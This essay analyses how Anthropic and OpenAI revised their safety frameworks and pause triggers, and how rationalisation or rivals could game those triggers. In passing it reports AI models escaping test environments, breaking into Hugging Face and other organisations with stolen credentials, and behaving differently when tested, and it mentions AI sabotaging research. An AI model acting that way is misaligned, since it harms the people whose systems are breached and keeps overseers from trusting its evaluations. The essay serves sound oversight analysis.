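People also avoid finding out how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between two payments for themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the partner $1, while option B gave them $5 each. When choosers knew this, 74 percent took B. In a second version, they still received $6 for A and $5 for B, but did not know which option was better for the partner. They could click a button to find out at no cost, but 44 percent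 never did. When the payments were in fact the same as in the first version, only 38 percent chose B.

A developer can avoid finding out whether a model is dangerous by postponing a test or defining it to exclude the most worrying models. If an unproven condition counts as unmet, a danger that nobody tests for cannot trigger a pause.

In the third experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of participants read the documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and the pair then tried to agree on a settlement. When participants knew their roles before reading the documents, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned their roles afterwards. The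 two sides' guesses were also more than twice as far apart when they knew their roles first, although everybody had read the same evidence and had a reason to be accurate.

This suggests settling what a condition means before anyone knows which reading will be convenient, though a developer always knows that it is the party the condition will restrict.

These participants were individuals deciding quickly and for small sums. A developer has many employees, some of them hired to look for dangers. Anthropic asks its staff to criticise the methods in each Risk Report before the chief executive approves it. Such criticism can work. In a follow-up to the lawsuit experiment, failures to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent when participants first had to consider the weaknesses in their own case. But colleagues may share the same bias, since they have the same deadlines and often own shares in the company.

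Evidence from real organisations is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable with their own. The unions tended to name higher-paying districts than the boards did, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. Choosing comparable districts is much like choosing a baseline for AI progress. The IMF's over-optimistic loan forecasts fit the same pattern. None of this evidence gives an error rate for AI developers, but it is enough to show that good faith is a weak protection.

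### How Anthropic revised its policy

Anthropic's policy has the longest public record of revisions. The company has changed it eight times since September 2023 and lists the changes at the end of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Four of them are directly relevant to rationalisation.

**The autonomy threshold, October 2024.** The first version of Anthropic's policy automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to acquire resources and keep itself running without human help. Version 2.0 replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which only prompts further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had wanted a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought these abilities, at the levels first considered, required ASL-3, its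 third level of safeguards.

This loosened the policy. The same revision raised the limit on improvements a model could accumulate between full assessments from three months' worth to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. It also replaced a fixed sixfold safety margin between a model and the threshold with an informal estimate.

But version 2.0 also made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. The new version also added a threshold for AI research. The changelog does not record how close Anthropic's models were to the old autonomy threshold. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), all of them still required only the second level of safeguards in May 2025, so the old threshold was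 probably not about to impose any new requirements in October 2024.

**The security standard, May 2025.** Anthropic made this change much closer to its first activation of ASL-3, which came later the same month. ASL-3 includes a standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders it did not require protection against were highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

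The stated reason was that the danger ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. They would be more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights. For the danger from automated research, Anthropic was worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from within, which does not generally depend on theft.

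The argument is coherent but has a gap, because one thief who published the weights would give everybody an unguarded model. It also includes no new discovery, and Anthropic could have worked out in 2023 that few of its employees could steal the weights. Of the four changes, this one looks most like moving a requirement because the company was about to have to meet it.

However, Anthropic activated the standard without proof that any model was dangerous. Version 2.2 required it to act as though a model had passed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Anthropic thus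 took on the burden of proof in the same month that it narrowed what the standard required.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework removed what Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls implied unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons: it was hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, governments were not interested in regulation, and no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. RAND describes its own top level of security as "currently not possible".

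This was a large loosening. Anthropic says it deliberately made the change before reaching the higher levels, though according to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years.

Version 3.0 also dropped a nearer threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and kept only the more distant one for dramatic acceleration. If a model reached the nearer threshold, version 2.2 required the company to explain how it had brought the risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals down to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic no longer commits to producing that explanation.

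The burden of proof also changed. Under version 3.4, the research threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, so the rule no longer favours stronger safeguards when Anthropic's researchers cannot agree.

In version 3.0, the surviving research threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 to better reflect its intentions. It called the revision mostly a clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. In July it added the exclusion of steady or slowing progress, on the grounds that such a trend may continue.

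The change that took effect on 8 July narrowed the threshold, and it came very late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed with the company that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

If Anthropic narrowed the threshold to avoid meeting it, the change did not work for long. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows the company's statements to prospective investors. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the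 threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since the report was about a single model and the amendment was about where the research is going.

This announcement is the best evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic will always find a reason to deny that its trigger has been met. The estimate of 1.9 was slightly below double, so the company could have said that doubling was unproven. But it also had outside reasons to make the announcement. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had said publicly that the threshold looked already crossed. A company selling shares also has legal reasons not to understate a risk. In the earlier amendment, Anthropic conceded that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News'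 *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

Declaring the threshold met also had fewer consequences under version 3.4 than under version 2.2. Under version 2.2, a model that caused dramatic acceleration would have required security able to stop theft by states. Under version 3.4, the declaration leads to a delay only if one of the conditions about competitors also holds. Anthropic could therefore be frank about the first condition without the rule forcing it to stop.

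### The dispute over the dropped promise

Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's safety work. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, where he gives his own views and not the company's, he distinguishes ambitious but achievable goals from those that were out of reach. Making models resistant to jailbreaks for weapons advice was achievable, but it took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy.

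However, Karnofsky saw no way to achieve security against state-backed thieves in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the company's work so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think this would be good for Anthropic or the world. Staff who write risk assessments under such a rule must always argue either that a model is below the threshold or that the safeguards are good enough, because the alternative is a disaster for the company. He expects them to describe the risks more honestly when their conclusions can't lead to that outcome.

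Williams and Freund also say the old arrangement gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached. They compare three options. The company could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow.

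This defence supports much of the critics' case. If people at Anthropic felt pressure to find their models below the threshold, the company was in danger of reasoning its way around its trigger, as the experiments would lead us to expect. Removing the penalty reduces the temptation to misjudge a model, but it also removes the protection the penalty was meant to provide, since Anthropic can now report a high risk accurately and carry on.

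Williams and Freund worry about this themselves. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have broken a public promise and attracted scrutiny, and a pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was real. They doubt that a report admitting an unacceptable risk would have the same effect. They are less troubled than some, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

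Others had taken the promise literally. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some critics recall Anthropic employees assuring them that the policy bound the company. Version 2.2 supports their reading, since it opens by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

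Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He admits that it was easy to get a different impression, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The warning was in a footnote, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version broadened it to any developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would make a significant effort to persuade the American government to regulate.

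The promise was therefore always conditional. But Anthropic rewrote the rule in advance instead of using the old exception, which would have been the narrower way out. Its policy says that the situation it fears, in which one developer stops while careless ones press ahead, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky doesn't think it would have been obviously wrong to wait until the exception applied, but on balance he preferred to change the policy early and wishes it had happened sooner.

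Karnofsky in a sense agrees that the promise failed because it became burdensome, since that burden is his main argument. The important question is whether Anthropic learned something about the burden after 2023. It did learn that tests gave much less decisive answers than it expected, and that governments acted more slowly than it had hoped. But the company had expected from the beginning that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and a unilateral promise is most useful when others do not cooperate. One executive told TIME, in remarks quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but competitors were already an obvious possibility in 2023.

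The argument was still going on in October 2026. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed the abandoned commitments among the reasons to question what Anthropic really is. Amodei answered by pointing to decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological requests very aggressively. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but the company made them case by case, so they do not show that it will keep a written promise.

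### Telling learning from rationalisation

A developer has to revise its framework to apply what it learns, so a revision alone doesn't prove that the developer is evading its own trigger. A revision that suits the developer doesn't prove it either, since the old rule may have been too strict. But outsiders can check several other things.

They can ask what the developer knows now that it did not know when it wrote the rule. Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests is supported by years of testing and a laboratory trial, but the narrowing of the security standard has little such support.

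One check is to look at the direction of many revisions together. If experience alone drove them, some should strengthen rules that had proved too weak. Anthropic has tightened some rules. In 2025 it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and in 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But these changes mostly concern what Anthropic must examine and disclose. The important changes since 2025 to the conditions that would force it to stop have moved towards requiring fewer stops.

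The timing of a change also matters. A developer that changes a rule years before it could apply gives up nothing at the time and has little reason to be biased. Anthropic made the 2025 security change and the July 2026 threshold change within weeks of when they could matter. Late changes deserve a higher standard of explanation, but they aren't always suspect, because people often notice the flaws in a definition only when they try to use it.

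Another check is whether the developer would accept a similar argument for the opposite conclusion. Anthropic excluded steady progress because of what the trend might do next, so the check is whether it would have counted a borderline case for an equally speculative reason. The students with the paper strips would have failed this check, because they questioned the result only when it was bad.

Anthropic has set itself a standard of this sort for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. It also keeps the original wording of old goals so that readers can compare them with the results. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that in February the company had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it would build a system that matched its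 outside testers at finding jailbreaks, and that it finished the system in October 2026. Anthropic has made no similar promise about weakening thresholds.

A more radical proposal is "retroactive if-then commitments", under which developers would act as if they had written commitments several years ago and carry out whatever they would have promised then. Somebody writing in 2020 might well have said that companies should pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or come close. On this view, developers should pause at least until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and the developers have put them in place. The ambiguity of some cases would be no excuse, because developers should restrict a system when it looks potentially dangerous.

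The proposal helps guard against gradual redefinition, because people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But nobody can be sure what a company would have promised in 2020, so people can still reach the conclusion they prefer by imagining a stricter or more lenient commitment, depending on whether they are critics or developers. The proposal also ignores what has been learned since 2020. For example, a deceptive answer from a weak model in a contrived test may be much less dangerous than someone would have assumed then. And safety researchers might never agree on the safeguards, which would make the pause permanent.

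A more modest version avoids the guesswork by using rules that a developer has published. Whenever the developer changed a threshold or a safeguard, it would also assess new models under the old rules for a year or two and publish both results. It would not have to follow the old rules, but it would have to explain any case in which only the old rules required a stop.

Anthropic's announcement of November 2026 would be such a case. If the models Anthropic expects cause a dramatic acceleration, version 2.2 would require the company to hold them back until it had security against theft by states, unless it invoked the policy's escape clause. The current policy would require this only if one of its conditions about competitors was also met.

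## Can rivals or the developer manipulate the trigger on purpose?

Manipulation means deliberately arranging the evidence so that the trigger fires or doesn't fire. This differs from a developer persuading itself not to pause, since that developer at least believes its own argument. A conjunctive trigger is usually much easier to block than to set off.

### The cost of blocking and the cost of forcing

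Suppose a pause rule requires three conditions to hold at once, and changing how they appear takes 2, 5 and 9 units of money, effort or risk of exposure, respectively. If all three appear true, someone who wants to block the pause has to make only one appear false, and will choose the one that takes 2 units. If all three appear false, someone who wants to force a pause has to make them all appear true, which takes 2 + 5 + 9 = 16 units. If any one condition is enough for a pause, blocking it takes 16 units and forcing it takes 2.

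| Rule | Cost of blocking the pause | Cost of forcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if all three conditions hold | 2 | 16 |
| Pause if any one condition holds | 16 | 2 |

The gap is narrower when some conditions already appear true. If only the condition that costs 5 appears false, forcing a pause under the first rule costs 5 and blocking it costs nothing.

Adding a condition to a conjunctive trigger can never make it harder to block. For example, a fourth condition that takes 1 unit of effort to manipulate would lower the effort needed to block the trigger to 1 and raise the effort needed to force it to 17. Protecting the harder conditions doesn't make blocking harder either. If the developer raises the effort for the easiest of the original three conditions from 2 to 20, a manipulator will attack the one that takes 5.

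In a release rule, this asymmetry favours caution, since a researcher can block the release by publishing one working jailbreak.

The difficulty of manipulating a condition also depends on who is trying to do it. An outsider would struggle to change the result of a biology test inside a company, but the developer could choose an easier test. Similarly, a rival can more easily manipulate conditions that concern the rival itself.

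### What rivals can signal

Anthropic must delay while in the lead only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. A competitor can keep this condition from being met with almost no effort, by saying nothing about its work.

However, the competitor may not want to block a pause, since it would gain time to catch up if Anthropic stopped. To trigger the pause, it would have to show convincingly that it was far behind. Few companies would do so, because the same evidence would put off investors, customers and recruits. Hiding a strong model would not be enough, since Anthropic needs positive evidence that the competitor is behind. Concealment would work against a looser rule, under which a developer pauses whenever it knows of no close rival. The rival could keep its best model secret, wait for the leader to stop, and overtake it.

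Exaggeration has the opposite effect. When a company boasts to investors about its next model, other developers have a reason to doubt their own lead, and so a reason not to pause. This can happen even if the company never thought about anyone's safety framework.

News of a rival's progress can change a developer's plans. *When Announcements Replace Innovation*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches that draws on press reports, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" on 1 December 2025, just after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's best model on important benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, two to three weeks ahead of schedule. This was ordinary competition, since Google had launched a real product, but a misleading benchmark result might have had the same effect.

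Outsiders also learn about models late. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and did not announce the model until April. A competitor that judged Anthropic by its public models in March would have underestimated its capabilities.

Such gaps become more common as developers release models more cautiously. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it meets the company's safety standards. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models later the same month. Both companies disclosed what they were doing, but every unreleased model still makes it harder for other developers to get clear evidence that they lead, which can remove their duty to delay.

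A developer could also falsely claim to be holding back to get its competitors to do the same. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the company's next training run or will see the run begin. The blog still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the disclosure more credible than the same claim in a blog post.

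Even an honest pause can be partial. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects at Anthropic were continuing and would make up some of the lost time. A competitor that had promised to match Anthropic's pause could reasonably question how much work had stopped.

### Which rivals count, and when to look

A developer can also influence a condition about rivals by choosing how to interpret its terms. Suppose it must delay unless a rival will soon reach its level, and it expects three rivals to do so in two, five and nine months. It must delay if "soon" means within one month, but not if "soon" means within three months, because the first rival would then count. The developer could restore the duty to delay by deciding that this rival's models are too specialised to count.

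Anthropic's policy does not list which competitors count, so someone at the company who wanted to avoid a delay could include many of them and interpret "soon" broadly. This would weaken both of the company's duties to delay, because each added competitor makes it more likely that at least one is close, or that a close one is careless.

Without a common measure of capability, a developer can also cite whichever benchmark makes a rival look close. OpenAI has proposed publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as the nearest thing to a model's IQ. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult.

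When developers keep overtaking each other, each is ahead for part of the year. A developer that chooses when to check whether it is ahead can do so just after a rival's launch, when it is likely to be behind. A similar problem arises with a developer's own models. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every few months and may start using a model internally between two of them. The next report must then explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This makes it harder to use timing to avoid scrutiny, although staff may have been using the model for months by then.

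### A race between two firms

A simple game shows why conditions about rivals are attractive and why they may achieve little. Two firms each choose to pause or race. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

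Anthropic's argument against stopping alone has much the same structure, and Williams and Freund describe it as a collective action problem.

Suppose both firms now adopt the rule "pause only if clearly ahead". When they are level, neither is clearly ahead, so both race and get 1 each, as they would without the rule. If A is five months ahead and counts any lead over two months as clear, it pauses for three months, until B has narrowed the lead to two, and then both race. The rule therefore delays the race a little when one firm has a clear lead, but has no effect when the race is close.

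In this game, the rule "match the other firm if it is safe" means "pause if the other firm pauses". It requires two firms that are already pausing to continue, but two firms that are racing also comply with it, because neither has a pause to match. The rule prevents one firm from exploiting the other's restraint, but it cannot start a pause. If each firm waits for strong evidence that the other has paused, both can wait indefinitely.

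One of them could pause first. If A thinks B will follow with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 1, so A should pause if *q* is above one third. The odds get worse with more rivals. If five rivals each have an independent 80 percent chance of following, and the pause is worthless unless all of them do, the chance of success is 32.8 percent, just below the one-third threshold. But these figures overstate the risk of going first, because a firm that finds itself alone can resume racing.

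Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down if every rival did the same as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival would always refuse. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the company's call to slow down was genuine. Outsiders cannot tell from the game whether such an offer is sincere, because a sincere firm and an insincere one could both make it and carry on until the others agreed.

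Firms face this choice more than once, which can make restraint easier. Suppose A pauses for as long as B does, but races for ever once it discovers that B has raced. By racing, B gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and then loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Let *d* be the value to B of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Continued restraint is at least as good for B when:

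*3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 1/3*

If B can hide its racing for two rounds, it gets the payoff of 4 twice before A responds, and *d* must be at least 0.58 for restraint to hold. Secrecy therefore makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, even when neither firm has cheated yet. Restraint would be harder still if a short head start could decide the race, because B might then expect no later rounds in which A could punish it.

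These payoffs are assumed, and Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a developer can change them. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company known for a responsible practice attracts better staff, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies soon take more interest in that practice.

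Suppose a good reputation raised the payoff for pausing alone from 0 to 2. A firm whose rival was racing would then do better to pause, because it would get only 1 by racing too. But the rival would still prefer to race, because it would get 4 by racing alone and 3 if both paused. Both firms would pause only if the payoff for racing against a paused rival fell below 3, perhaps because customers or governments punished racing.

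Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience with recruiting. It shows that competitors copy popular practices, but not that they would copy an expensive pause. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi objects that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and he considers Anthropic's own safety standard badly inadequate.

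The game does not explain everything developers do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's decision to slow down in August 2026 with Meta's acceleration, so at least one developer has held back without waiting for all its competitors.

### Could OpenAI's exception start a race to the bottom?

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. When it announced this in April 2025, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure really governed the company's decisions. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported both reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* and understood the change to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical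 risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

To illustrate the sequence the critics fear, suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on an imaginary scale from 0 to 100. A rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40, and OpenAI lowers its own to 45. Another company, which has made no promises, now sees less reason to spend money on safety and launches a model at 20. OpenAI drops to 25. OpenAI has stayed more protective than the least careful company at every step, but its safeguards have lost more than two thirds of their score.

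OpenAI's limits would stop some versions of this. Two developers that both followed the clause could not keep driving each other's safeguards down, because the less careful one would have no worse competitor to cite. Each further drop would need a newcomer, or a company that was not following such a rule. OpenAI would also have to raise its safeguards again if the rival improved its own, because it is required to stay ahead.

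The limit on overall risk is less reliable. OpenAI must assess that its adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, but the clause does not set a baseline for the comparison. Suppose the company made ten adjustments, each raising the risk 2 percent above its previous level. It might honestly consider each increase too small to matter, yet the total increase would be about 22 percent (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). Measuring every change against the original level would prevent this drift.

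The full text of the framework is also looser than OpenAI's public summary, which mentions only a rival that *releases* a high-risk system. The framework's scenario also includes a rival that merely *develops* one. OpenAI would still have to confirm this rigorously, which would be difficult if nobody outside the rival can use the model. But a rival's announcement or a leak could become part of the evidence.

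OpenAI might also accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without acknowledging that it had adjusted anything. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The framework lists this among the ordinary grounds for a decision and does not attach the exception's conditions to it. OpenAI would still need to find that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, but that standard is loose.

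It would be hard for an outsider to trigger OpenAI's exception on purpose, because they would have to make all its conditions appear to be met. It would be easier for OpenAI, which judges the conditions itself.

OpenAI's recent conduct is some evidence against the sequence critics describe. In November 2026, the company said it was demanding stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training and accepting slower releases as a result. The clause may not last, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

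### Choosing what to test

A developer can manipulate the conditions about its own model in a different way, by choosing which test results to report. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 80 percent of the time. A developer that runs it once misses the ability in 20 percent of dangerous models. If it runs three independent versions and reports only the most reassuring result, it misses the ability in 49 percent of them, although every result it publishes is genuine. Models that recognise a test and behave differently during it further weaken the evidence about capability.

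OpenAI's framework restricts the choices the company can make that could affect the trigger, but still leaves room for some. Before running its automated tests, the company sets the scores that would suggest a threshold has been reached. It also promises to test models under conditions close to what a determined attacker could achieve. But the final decision rests on "holistic judgment". The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model in ambiguous cases, and the company chooses which version of an unfinished model to test.

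The best-documented case concerns the choice of model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models with extra training. OpenAI reasons that a model derived from a safe one will ordinarily be safe too, but it makes an exception if there is reason to believe the new version is significantly more capable.

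GPT-4.1 shows that a developer's label for a model can determine what the public learns about it. OpenAI may not have chosen the label to avoid a report, though, and the model may well have been behind the frontier.

The evidence on timing is similar. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it find "a good balance". Faster computers and better tools can shorten a review without weakening it, but a developer can also shorten one by leaving out the slow tests most likely to uncover a new danger. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the length of a review alone.

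Written reports might not expose the difference. Zvi values developers' published risk reports because they often contain facts that are alarming or embarrassing for the companies. But he doesn't know how to specify a report that a determined developer couldn't easily game. He thinks the reports are useful only as far as the people writing them respect their purpose.

In one case, a developer passed up an obvious chance to delay. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had critical cyberattack abilities. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations, and could have kept it private while asking for another month of testing.

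None of these cases proves that a developer or a rival deliberately manipulated a joint trigger. Proof would probably have to come from inside a company, such as messages showing that staff chose a test because they knew the model would pass it. Outsiders rarely see such messages, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that manipulation is rare. Opportunities for manipulation are much better documented, because many are visible in the published rules.

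## When developers held back, did a written trigger make them?

From May 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards, delayed releases and stopped parts of their training on several occasions. A written trigger caused such a decision only if the developer would have acted differently without it. Outsiders can't observe what the developer would have done, but they can check whether a clause applied at the time and whether the developer did what it required.

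### Acting without proof in 2025

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4, announced the same day, did not get the tighter controls, according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that, according to the company's modelling, a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

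The decision closely followed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which put the burden of proof on the company. But the rule did not delay the launch, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready.

An earlier version of the policy might have delayed it. In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would have defined the next level, ASL-4. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, this meant setting the capability thresholds and the tests for warning signs before training an ASL-3 model. The 2023 rule was therefore a joint condition requiring both safeguards for the current level and a finished definition of the next one.

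Anthropic had dropped its requirement about the next level, ASL-4, by the time Opus 4 came out. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the detailed tests were still missing, and that Anthropic's main list of changes did not mention the dropped promise, which appeared only in a marked-up copy of the policy. Anthropic thus followed one written condition on the launch after removing another that it had not met.

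OpenAI made a similar decision about biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and adding security controls. It later classified models as High without proof that they had crossed the threshold. OpenAI cited this as a precedent in August 2026, when it faced the same uncertainty about cyberattacks.

In both companies' 2025 decisions, the rule required safeguards that the developer could put in place while still selling the model, so obeying was much less burdensome than stopping would have been.

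### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the platform's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers in any task where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company announced this pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned run on hold for another ten days.

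The framework had no clause for such an incident. Its thresholds are based on what a model can do, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity. The breach happened during development, but the framework's main protection for a High model applies to release. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered all training and other work in which models used tools, and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

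OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the breach, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical. The framework covers only the second. OpenAI set its own terms for restarting the largest run. It would first assess the models' behaviour in smaller runs, validate the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment (that the models behave as intended). It did not say how much evidence would be enough.

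The breach led to a more definite rule. If OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This trigger is conjunctive because a pause requires both an alarm and a failure to disprove it, but uncertainty leads to a pause. The pause affects only one activity, so a false alarm disrupts little work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, people still have to carry it out.

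OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Sceptics suspected that the company gave up less by pausing than it seemed to, because a company whose models keep escaping their test environments has commercial reasons to fix its training anyway. Both accounts could be true. A pause that also serves the company's interests still reduces the risk, but it is weaker evidence that the company would pause when doing so was against its interests.

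### Anthropic's pause and the duty to match

After OpenAI's announcement, some critics called on Anthropic to announce a pause too, citing its promise to match safer competitors and its disclosure on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. At least one of these critics accepted that the promise did not strictly oblige Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic had no duty to match OpenAI's pause. It did not announce until November that it had met its threshold for automated research, and the duty also depends on competitors having contained the risk. OpenAI was pausing because its models had just escaped, which was evidence that it had not contained the risk.

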